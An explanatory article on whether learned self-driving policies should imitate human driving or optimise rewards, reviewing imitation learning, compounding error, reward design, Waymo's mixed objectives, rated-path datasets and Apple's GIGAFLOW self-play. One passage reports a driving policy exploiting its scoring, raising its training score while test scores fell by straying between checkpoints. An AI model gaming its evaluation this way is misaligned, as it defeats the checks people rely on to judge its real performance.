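# Humanlike or superhuman driving: what a learned vehicle policy should aim for

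## The two targets and what each one trains

A self-driving car's driving policy is the function that turns observations from cameras, and often radar and lidar, into steering and acceleration many times a second. For about two decades, engineers wrote much of it by hand, as separate programs for perceiving, predicting and planning. Neural networks have since taken over more and more of this work. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the decisive shift to 2024 and 2025. They treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software as the turning point because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

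Developers train a driving network to raise its score on a target, which can be either resemblance to recorded human driving or results, such as arriving without a collision. A car that copies people learns their errors and aggressiveness along with their skill. Rewarding only results may produce a car that rarely hits anything but confuses other road users. Engineers, companies and regulators disagree about which target to use and how well a car needs to drive.

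### Learning from recordings and learning from reward

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, engineers cut the recordings into pairs, each holding a situation and what the human did in it, and adjust the network until it predicts the human's action from the situation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, write the objective as

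$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of recordings, $s$ a situation, $a$ the human's action, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation. Training raises the average log-probability of what people did. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is very large when the policy gives almost no probability to something that people do fairly often.

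Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, nearly always in simulation. The policy drives, a reward function turns each outcome into a number, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds away weighs about 37% as much as one happening now. The reward can be very short. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their policy +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

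Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning needs a reward. It averages that reward over the situations the policy reaches through its own driving, including the bad ones, whereas cloning averages over situations that human drivers reached.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly too wide. The car is now a little off the line that human drivers take, where the recordings contain few examples. The policy's next prediction is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car further off the line. Researchers call this compounding error.

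Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert visited, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving. It has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability $\varepsilon$, and may then keep making mistakes for up to $T$ further steps. At ten decisions a second for ten seconds, $T = 100$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, one would expect 0.1 mistakes if no mistake led to others, but the bound allows 10.

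How fast the error grows depends on the details of the training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the log-probability objective can avoid quadratic growth if, among other conditions, the network is able to represent the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, answer that such results require matching the expert more exactly than is feasible when actions are continuous, as steering is. They proved that for smooth, simple policies the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate actions by diffusion, a randomised process, can avoid this worst case, as can training on recordings that are spread widely enough.

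Current driving models plan turns better than they drive them. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested leading models only on turns. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, the four models with a score planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. When six models had to drive the turns themselves in simulators rebuilt from real driving data, they passed 36% on average and the best passed 68%, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Inside a junction, one model's plan drifted out of a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and on 12% when it started from its own.

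Most of these models also drift on straight roads but steer back, so drift alone does not explain the failures. Inside the junction, they often could not recover. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry, towards whichever side the model handled worse, made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

The standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), also comes from Ross and colleagues. The learner drives, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and those examples go into the next round of training. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that cannot turn at junctions, and tested it in 433 simulated scenes. It scored zero in 247 of them, usually for leaving the road or the route. Further training on human recordings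 cut that number to 91, and training on situations the policy had itself reached, with corrections computed from a map, cut it to about 35. Compounding error is therefore a defect of cloning from fixed recordings, and since imitation in a broader sense can repair much of it, it is not by itself a reason to stop aiming at human driving.

### What "humanlike" can mean

People use the word for at least three properties, and arguments about the right target often slide between them.

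The easiest way to measure how humanlike a policy is is by path error, the distance between the car's trajectory and the one a human drove. However, path error is a poor guide to how well the car drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published planners and found no significant relation between path error and the quality of driving in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the planner with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score.

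Humanlike can also mean driving in a way that others can predict. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) borrows a definition of predictability from robotics research, the extent to which people can anticipate a machine's motion, and proposes measuring it by comparing a car's trajectories with large records of normal human driving. Similarity to human driving is a convenient proxy for predictability, but it can mislead. A bus that halts at every stop on its route is easy to predict, though it moves quite differently from the cars around it. Conversely, a car can follow a human's line to within centimetres but brake for a pedestrian half a second late, long enough for the pedestrian to conclude that it will not yield.

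The remaining sense is a level of safety similar to people's, with about as many crashes per kilometre and about the same severity. A policy could match that level while behaving in ways nobody expects, for example by hitting others less often but getting hit from behind more often.

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* shows that a single score mixing these properties can penalize a policy for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. She defines humanlike driving as "blending in", or behaving in a way statistically consistent with human drivers, and examines a Waymo benchmark for the realism of simulated road users. Collisions and departures from the road make up half of the benchmark's score. She constructed a policy that repeats the recorded human trajectories exactly, except that it never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have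 placed it 35th of 36 on the public leaderboard, far below a policy that repeats the recordings unchanged. In a sample of 5,000 scenarios, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, since the data record ordinary driving. She recommends measuring safety separately from resemblance to human drivers.

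### Which human?

Whether a vehicle is "safer than a human" depends on the driver it is compared with. The average driver is a statistical figure that includes drunk, tired and newly licensed drivers, who affect the average considerably. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk of a crash by 37. A careful and competent driver, who is skilled, attentive and unimpaired, sets a stricter standard. The strictest standard is the best that any driver or machine could have done given the physics of the situation, with no allowance for human reaction time.

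Whether a policy counts as superhuman depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average driver has four crashes per million kilometres, a careful and competent driver has two, and one is unavoidable for anyone. A policy with three crashes over the same distance is superhuman compared with the average driver but worse than the careful one, and two of its three crashes were avoidable. A company could truthfully advertise that the policy beats the average driver, even if a court focused on the other two facts.

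### One hundred drivers at a stop sign

Both targets can be applied to a made-up case in which cameras record 100 drivers at a stop sign where the crossing road is empty. Seventy stop completely and 30 roll through at 5 km/h.

Suppose that in 100 recordings, drivers stop 70 times and roll through 30 times. Training a policy on log-probability sets its chance $p$ of rolling through to the value that maximises $70\log(1-p)+30\log p$, which is $p = 0.3$. Even if the recordings come from 70 people who always stop and 30 who never do, a policy with no information about which driver it is copying will stop at some junctions and roll through others. If its engineers make it always take its most probable action, it will stop every time and so drive more lawfully than the people it learned from.

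If the policy is instead trained to predict a single speed $v$ with the smallest squared error, it minimizes $70v^2 + 30(v-5)^2$. The minimum is at $v = 1.5$, so the car creeps over the line at 1.5 km/h, which none of the 100 drivers did. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes this as the mode-averaging problem of regression-based planners, in which the average of paths that go left and paths that go right runs between them and may be unsafe. Measured by mean squared error against the recordings, the creeping car still looks the most humanlike. Its error is 5.25, compared with 7.5 for a car that always stops and 10.5 for one that rolls at random 30% of the time, as the population does.

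Now give a policy no recordings, only a cost $c$ for each second of travel and a penalty $C$ for a collision. If stopping takes $\Delta t$ seconds and lowers the probability of a collision by $\Delta p$, it pays only when

$$\Delta p \cdot C > c\,\Delta t$$

With a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.001 for each second, a three-second stop raises the expected reward only if it cuts the collision risk by more than 0.3 percentage points. At a junction the car can see is empty, the reduction is close to zero, so the car never stops. It has no reason to slow to 5 km/h either. The designer can add a penalty for passing a stop sign, but only after recognizing the need for one. As Knox and colleagues point out, a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. Cornelisse and colleagues give the more obvious example of a policy rewarded only for arriving safely, which may learn to get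 there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### The case for each target

The argument for copying people starts from how hard such a list is to write. Driving well involves progress, comfort, law and fuel, as well as the interests of passengers, cyclists, residents and others, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Good driving is much easier to show than to define, which is the usual motive for imitation learning, as Foster and colleagues note. People also drive by unwritten rules. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) argues that traffic law cannot fully codify these rules, and that a car which follows them is easier for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to understand. Lu and colleagues warn that policies trained on reward alone may be "technically safe but unnatural" and get stuck where progress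 depends on coordinating with others.

Published hand-written rewards support this caution. Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions for driving, and seven gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked. By the team's rough estimate, none of the nine required driving safer than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of them came from a racing game. Leniency has a practical reason, since a heavy collision penalty early in training can teach a clumsy policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can raise the penalty as the policy improves. Their survey shows that researchers wrote poor rewards, but good ones may still be possible.

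Those who favour explicit goals answer that the recordings are flawed too. People speed, get distracted and crash, and a policy trained only to match them is not trained to do better. Nebot and Berrio Perez apply this criticism to both performance and "human-style biases". The problem is worst in rare emergencies, where the recordings contain few examples and the drivers in them often reacted badly. Lu and colleagues add that imitation gives the policy no explicit penalty for collisions, so it has to learn that they are bad from recordings in which they rarely occur.

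A developer can also improve the recordings, for instance by deleting the 30 drivers who rolled through the stop sign. The clone then stops every time, but someone has had to decide that rolling is wrong, and imitation was supposed to make such judgements about good driving unnecessary. In the training process that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as common for large driving models, developers first clone selected examples of good driving, then apply reinforcement learning with rewards for safety and smoothness, concentrating on rare and dangerous situations. They must still decide how much weight to give the reward when it conflicts with how people drive.

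## Waymo's experiments with adding safety rewards to imitation

Waymo's researchers ran into the limits of plain imitation in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). They trained a network on about 30 million examples of real driving, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving. To make the task easier, they gave the network an overhead drawing of the road, with other road users as boxes, instead of raw camera images. The network output the path the car should follow. Even so, the cloned policy sometimes got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or drove into it.

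One cause was that the network could learn a shortcut from the car's own recent motion, which was part of its input. A person stopping at a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so a network can learn to continue braking that has begun without learning to brake for the sign. When it drives by itself, the braking never begins. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

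Waymo's researchers invented driving errors to counter drift. They took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60° and drew a smooth path back to the recorded line. They kept the altered paths that hit other cars or left the road, and added penalties that grew as the car's predicted outline overlapped with another road user or with ground beyond the road. The recordings contained no collisions, so the invented errors supplied examples where the collision penalty applied. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation terms for a random half of the examples.

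In 20 variations of the parked-car scene, the final version crashed in about 10%, while the others crashed in about half. It also recovered from all 20 off-centre starts on a curve, while the plain clone recovered from none. But the clone had the smaller path error on ordinary recordings. When the final version came up fast behind a much slower car, it tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning in simulation for such rare or highly interactive situations.

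### A reward added to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* took that step four years later. Lu and colleagues trained a policy on the sum of the two objectives given in the previous section:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance to the recordings counts against reward. The method's name, BC-SAC, joins behavioural cloning to soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward $R$ is the sum of two terms, both based on distances in metres:

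$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_{\text{collision}}-1,\;0)$$

$$R_{\text{off-road}}=\mathrm{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\;-2,\;0)$$

Here $d_{\text{collision}}$ is the gap to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car 40 cm from another vehicle receives −0.6, and one touching it receives −1. A car half a metre inside the road edge receives −0.5, and one a metre beyond it receives −2. These graded penalties led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

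The reward does not account for traffic lights, comfort or progress, so a car parked in the middle of an empty lane receives the maximum reward, which is zero. Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the reward this simple because they expected the policy to learn the rest from the human recordings.

### Sorting the scenes by difficulty

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Most driving is uneventful. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) judged that the recording car was the only road user moving in about half of a random sample of Waymo's fleet data. They trained a network to predict a scene's difficulty, defined as how likely Waymo's planning software was to collide or nearly collide when it drove the scene again in simulation.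 Giving difficult scenes more weight cut an imitation policy's collisions by 15%, with a tenth of the training data.

Lu and colleagues used this difficulty score to choose training scenes and to rank test scenes. All their methods did best when trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. For that setting, the table gives the percentage of scenes in which the policy collided or left the road, and the distance it covered as a share of the recorded driver's distance.

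| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

Adversarial imitation, a stronger method than cloning, has the policy drive in simulation while a second network learns to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The policy learns to make that distinction harder. In the paper's headline result, the mixed policy fails over 38% less often than adversarial imitation on the hardest 1% of scenes (2.59% versus 4.21%). Compared with plain cloning, it fails 55% less often.

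Over all scenes, the mixed policy had 23% fewer failures than plain cloning, but it no longer beat adversarial imitation, which failed slightly less often. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. The mixed policy also covered 12% less ground than the recorded drivers. A car that travels less far in ten seconds has fewer chances to hit something, so some of the policy's gain may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without many more failures, while a large one made the driving worse. The ranked scenes came from a separate pool of recordings, so the columns are not strict subsets of one test set. That may be why every policy failed more often on "all scenes" than on the hardest half.

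The policy trained on reward alone chose extreme steering and acceleration far more often than the recorded drivers did. The reward allows this because it does not penalise any path that keeps a metre clear of vehicles and road edges, however jerky the path is. Lu and colleagues had warned that such policies may be safe but unnatural. Their policy was unnatural, but it was not especially safe. In one test it slowed down inside a junction and the car behind ran into it.

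### Human habit in common scenes, reward in rare ones

Lu and colleagues explain the mixed policy's results by the different situations in which each term has influence. The imitation term strongly favours human behaviour where there are many recordings. It gives no direct guidance in situations no recorded driver entered, but the reward still does. The results fit this explanation, since adding the reward to cloning cut failures by 55% on the hardest 1% of scenes but by only 23% over all scenes.

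The made-up stop sign from the previous section shows what the mixture does in an ordinary scene. At an empty crossing, stopping and rolling through both earn a reward of zero, so the policy copies the recordings and rolls through 30% of the time. Now suppose a hedge hides the crossing road, people still roll through 30% of the time, and rolling lowers the expected reward by 1. The policy then picks the probability $p$ of rolling that maximises

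$$-p+\lambda\,\big[0.7\log(1-p)+0.3\log p\big]$$

With $\lambda=10$ the policy rolls 28% of the time, with $\lambda=1$ it rolls 16%, and with $\lambda=0.1$ about 3%. A mixture of this kind makes a bad human habit rarer but cannot remove it, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

Neither the recordings nor the reward determines the right $\lambda$. Lu and colleagues found that a middle value worked best in their tests, and they acknowledge choosing the trade-off by rule of thumb. In practice they alternated the two kinds of training, making one imitation update for every eight reward updates. They found this ratio by trying different combinations of settings.

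### Traffic that could not react

The other road users in these simulations followed their recorded paths regardless of what the policy did. If the policy's car braked where the original driver had not, the car behind drove into it.

Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the mixed policy and 40 of adversarial imitation by cause. In 15 of the mixed policy's failures, a replayed road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. A real driver might have braked in many of those cases. But unexpected braking does cause rear-end collisions on real roads, and a simulation with replayed traffic cannot show how many of the 15 would have happened with real drivers. The reward contains no term for lanes, and the mixed policy also had 7 collisions after straying into another lane, compared with none for adversarial imitation.

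Testing among replayed cars can also make a policy look safer than it is. In *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) trained policies to control a car's speed through a roundabout among replayed cars, then tested them among simulated cars that reacted. A policy trained on reward alone crashed in 17% of scenes with replayed traffic and 40% with reactive traffic. A policy trained on an equal mix of imitation and safety rewards crashed in 32% and 77%. The reactive cars followed a crude rule and themselves crashed in about a fifth of scenes, so the exact crash rates mean little, but the increases are large. Training the reward-only policy in both kinds of traffic nearly closed its gap, with crashes in 17% of replayed scenes and 21% of reactive ones.

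Developers still have a reason to use replay. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains among replayed cars, arguing that once other drivers respond to the car, the recorded human path is no longer a valid answer to the situation. Making traffic more realistic therefore leaves less to imitate. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training among reactive cars gave results more than 23% better over the first second of driving, while training among replayed cars did better after four to six seconds. An even mix was the most robust.

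Waymo has since moved away from replay. The system described in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes large-scale simulation with realistic responses, and feedback for reinforcement learning. Waymo (2026) called replay insufficient because recorded traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". The simulated drivers must then drive well, and resembling recorded drivers does not guarantee that. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compared learned models of other drivers and found that those closest to recorded behaviour were not always the best at avoiding a car that did something new.

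### Whose driving was recorded

Lu and colleagues describe their recordings as human driving, but the recordings came from a fleet that Waymo operated in one city, not from a sample of the public. Bronstein and colleagues, whose data Lu and colleagues used, note that the "expert" in such recordings can be a combination of human drivers and well-tested planning software. The policy may therefore be partly copying earlier planning software.

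Waymo's fleet drivers probably speed and look at their phones less than the public does, which makes their driving better to imitate. A company that learns from its customers' cars, as Tesla does, has to pick out the good drivers first. But similarity to Waymo's recordings is weak evidence that a policy drives as local people expect, because if the fleet drove more cautiously than other local drivers, a perfect imitation of it would too.

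### Safety scores that can veto a humanlike path

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later changed how the two aims combine, because a path can lie very close to a human's and still be dangerous. A small sideways error while overtaking can cause a crash. In an emergency, stopping two metres beyond where the human did may mean hitting the car in front, while stopping two metres short of that point is usually harmless. The usual imitation penalty treats both errors alike.

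Their policy chooses among 8,192 candidate paths, which the team obtained by clustering recorded human ones. A simulator gives each candidate a safety score $S$ between 0 and 1. The score multiplies a mark for avoiding at-fault collisions, a mark for staying on the road, and a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. The team then combines $S$ with similarity to the human path, using fixed weights of 1.0 and 0.1. Their formula simplifies to a target probability for each path of

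$$p\;\propto\; S\cdot e^{-0.1\,d}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the candidate and the human path, taken over eight points in four seconds. Doubling the safety score makes up for about 7 units of distance, which corresponds to a path running 2.5 m to one side of the human's throughout. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a path with a safety score of zero gets a probability of zero however human it looks. Waymo's sum of reward and log-probability had no such veto.

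A second round of training uses direct preference optimisation, a technique from language models, where it usually compares a better answer with a worse one. Here, the method samples 1,024 paths from the policy and picks two: the path with the highest combined score, and the most humanlike path among those with a safety score below 0.3. Training then makes the first path more likely relative to the second.

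On the NAVSIM benchmark, a policy trained only on similarity to humans scored 82.5 out of 100, and one trained only on the rules scored 87.2. A policy trained on both scored 88.8, and the second round raised this to 90.0. The recorded human drives scored 94.8. The rule-only policy stayed on the road more reliably than the imitation-only policy and made more progress, but it avoided at-fault collisions in fewer scenes (95.3% against 97.6%) and left less time to react. Shang and colleagues describe its behaviour as aggressive. Human recordings evidently contain safety information that this set of rules lacks.

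These scores make the method look better than it is, because it was trained on the same measure the benchmark uses for scoring. On Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the policy has to drive the car, it completed 30.6% of routes without a violation, compared with 30.0% for the best of the older systems in the comparison.

### Ratings in place of the recorded path

Each of these methods treats the recorded driver's path as the single example of what a human would do, even where braking earlier or changing lanes would have been just as good. Some recent work scores several alternatives for each scene. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses a simulator to score them, while Waymo has collected judgements from people.

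Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of about 12 hours of Waymo driving in unusual situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For part of the dataset, trained raters picked three possible five-second paths per scene and scored each out of 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when faults combine. A new path gets the score of a rated path if it stays close to it. At higher speeds, this means within about a metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond that, the score falls steeply, to a minimum of 4.

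*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and two universities, used these marks as a reward. A cloned policy was a poor starting point because its proposals for a scene were nearly identical and received nearly identical marks, which left little to learn from. The team therefore had it propose two paths for each of eight intentions, such as accelerating, slowing down or changing lanes, and rewarded the paths that scored above the average of the 16. On scenes kept out of training, the average mark rose from 7.70 to 8.21.

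The recorded drives average 8.13 on this measure, while the best of 128 varied proposals averages 9.14, so raters often preferred another path to the one the car had taken. Lu, Huang and colleagues call the recorded drives human, although Xu and colleagues say the dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving. The evidence that training on ratings beats the recordings is weak, because the team trained on 338 sequences, tested on 100, and used the test score to choose which version of the policy to report.

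The policy can also learn to exploit the scoring. In one variant, the score kept rising on training scenes while it fell on test scenes. The official measure checks a path only at three and five seconds, so the path can stray in between. To prevent this, the team checked it every second during training.

Ratings measure what raters approve of rather than what drivers do, and that approval depends on the raters' instructions, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Taken literally, Waymo's marking scheme gives a path with a single safety fault an 8, the same score as a path that brakes needlessly and is also inefficient. The raters also judged each path against the recorded movements of other road users, so they too were looking at traffic that could not react.

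Recent systems still tie the policy to imitation with a hand-set weight. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving competition, starts with an imitation policy and tunes it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty, weighted at 0.02, for straying from the original. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly use human data to anchor self-play. *AXE* picks its paths for safety, progress and closeness to human driving, but not comfort, so they can be less smooth than a person's. Its training labels also omit the state of traffic lights, so it can run a red light.

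## Driving learned without any human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, without using any recordings of human driving.

The method is self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy being trained also control the other road users. The traffic therefore reacts, unlike the replayed cars in Waymo's 2022 experiments, and it changes as training goes on. At first every car swerves and crashes, so a policy that just stays on the road does well. Once all the copies can do that, the remaining reward comes from merging, crossing and turning among competent drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because the exercises get harder without anyone designing them.

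### One network, many kinds of driver

GIGAFLOW's world consists of eight synthetic town maps with 136 km of lanes, which the team stretched, skewed and mirrored into 128 variants. Each simulation run places up to 150 road users at random spots and gives each a destination. The policy receives data on nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights rather than camera images. It also receives the position, size and speed of up to 20 other road users, but not their destinations. One small network drives everything from pedestrian-sized agents to large vehicles and learns from all their experience at once. The full training run took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

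If all the copies had the same reward, the policy would only ever meet one kind of driver. The simulator therefore draws separate reward weights for each road user at the start of a run. Reaching the final destination earns 1 point. A collision at $v$ metres per second costs

$$\alpha + 0.1\,v$$

points, where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. At 36 km/h, then, a collision costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. The penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light varies between 0 and 1, so some drivers lose almost nothing by running the light.

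Each road user receives its own weights as part of its input, but never anyone else's, so it has to judge from another car's movements whether that car will stop. The team also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style, from cautious to aggressive, by setting the weights.

### Benchmark results

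Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them. Scores are out of 100, and the CARLA scores are averages over three sets of routes.

| Benchmark | Task | Other cars | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Long routes with staged hazards | Scripted | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded traffic | Follow lanes by a simple rule | 93.8 | 92.2 |
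| Waymax | 8-second scenes from recorded traffic | Follow recorded paths, at speeds set by a simple rule | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

The team computed the Waymax score itself, from progress, collisions and departures from the road. On that benchmark the policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a behavioural clone. The team reviewed all 187 collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In 42% of the 187, the policy's car already overlapped another road user, typically a pedestrian, when the scene began. But the policy followed the recorded driver's path less closely than the clone did, with an error of 5.9 m against 2.3 m.

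These tests are only partly among human drivers, although the paper describes them that way. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were, but the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, controls their speed. They cannot reproduce human behaviour such as hesitating, waving someone through or getting annoyed. None of the three benchmarks scores which car gives way to which.

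The most quoted result is that the policy drove for 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, the team cites about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco ride-hailing. But in this test, all 50 cars ran copies of the same policy with their weights set for safety. The team also switched off the random disturbances in the cars' motion and made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The result shows that these copies almost never crash into each other, but it cannot show that the policy is safer than an average human driver on a road full of humans.

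GIGAFLOW's policy would also need a separate system to turn camera images into a list of objects. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) removed that need in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They trained a self-play teacher with randomised reward weights, trained a second network to copy it from crude rendered images, and then adapted the second network's vision to real camera data. In a photorealistic simulator, the second network scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network design trained on human paths.

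### How the team measured realism

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the driving "naturalistic". Their main quantitative evidence comes from the 2023 version of Waymo's realism benchmark for simulated road users, which compares simulated speeds, accelerations, distances and collisions with those in recordings. Cornelisse criticised this benchmark for mixing safety with resemblance to human driving. The GIGAFLOW policy scored 0.62, a little over halfway between a policy that kept every road user parked (0.50) and recorded human driving (0.72). The best model trained on human data scored 0.66.

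The component scores are more informative than the total. The GIGAFLOW policy and the parked cars both scored 0.95 for collisions, but people rarely collide either, so a high score here is weak evidence of humanlike driving. The policy avoids crashes about as reliably as the people in the recordings, but its speeds differ from theirs. It scored 0.26 for speed, while recorded humans scored 0.56 and models trained on human data mostly scored between 0.33 and 0.48.

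### What the reward had already decided

The paper also calls its reward "minimalistic", yet the reward has nine terms. Three cover the destination, collisions and leaving the road, and a fourth is a small penalty for time. The other five concern how the car drives. They reward it for keeping to its lane, facing the right way along it and moving forward at more than a crawl, and they penalise reversing, running red lights and accelerating or steering harshly. The map gave each lane a direction and driving against it reduced the reward, so the policy did not discover by itself that cars keep to a particular side of the road.

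In a small experiment without that term, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, put ten agents on a grid of streets and rewarded them for reaching goals and avoiding collisions. They repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the agents learned to keep left, and in others they learned to keep right. An agent from a left-driving group did badly among nine right-driving ones, although both groups drove well among themselves.

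Results on the nuPlan benchmark also suggest that the extra reward terms matter. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play policy with a plain reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It scored 39 out of 100 for comfort and 92 for driving in the correct direction, while GIGAFLOW scored 96 and 99.6. The two policies also differ in scale and training maps, so the reward alone cannot explain these gaps.

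Still, the reward has no term for merging alternately from two lanes into one, waiting for a gap before turning across traffic, or negotiating a crowded roundabout. The GIGAFLOW policy learned all of these, some of them only after 90 million km or more. Any driver needs these skills to reach a destination in dense traffic without crashing, and self-play seems to find such skills reliably. A team in Estonia tested whether it also finds the human answer where several answers would work equally well.

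### An attempt to build on it in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, want to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, a mid-sized Estonian city. They trained two networks on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, using GIGAFLOW's recipe of randomised reward weights. The networks had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's. The transformer, which was better at avoiding crashes, trained on 57 years of driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500.

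The Tartu policy scored between 17 and 29 on CARLA's three sets of routes, where GIGAFLOW had scored between 92 and 99. On Waymax it collided in 2.2% of scenes. Its collisions on CARLA were about as rare as GIGAFLOW's, and its low scores there came mainly from wrong turns, blocked cars and broken traffic rules. Because the networks were small and lightly trained, the Tartu results do not show how a full-size GIGAFLOW policy would perform. They are useful for their tests of traffic manners, which the GIGAFLOW benchmarks left out.

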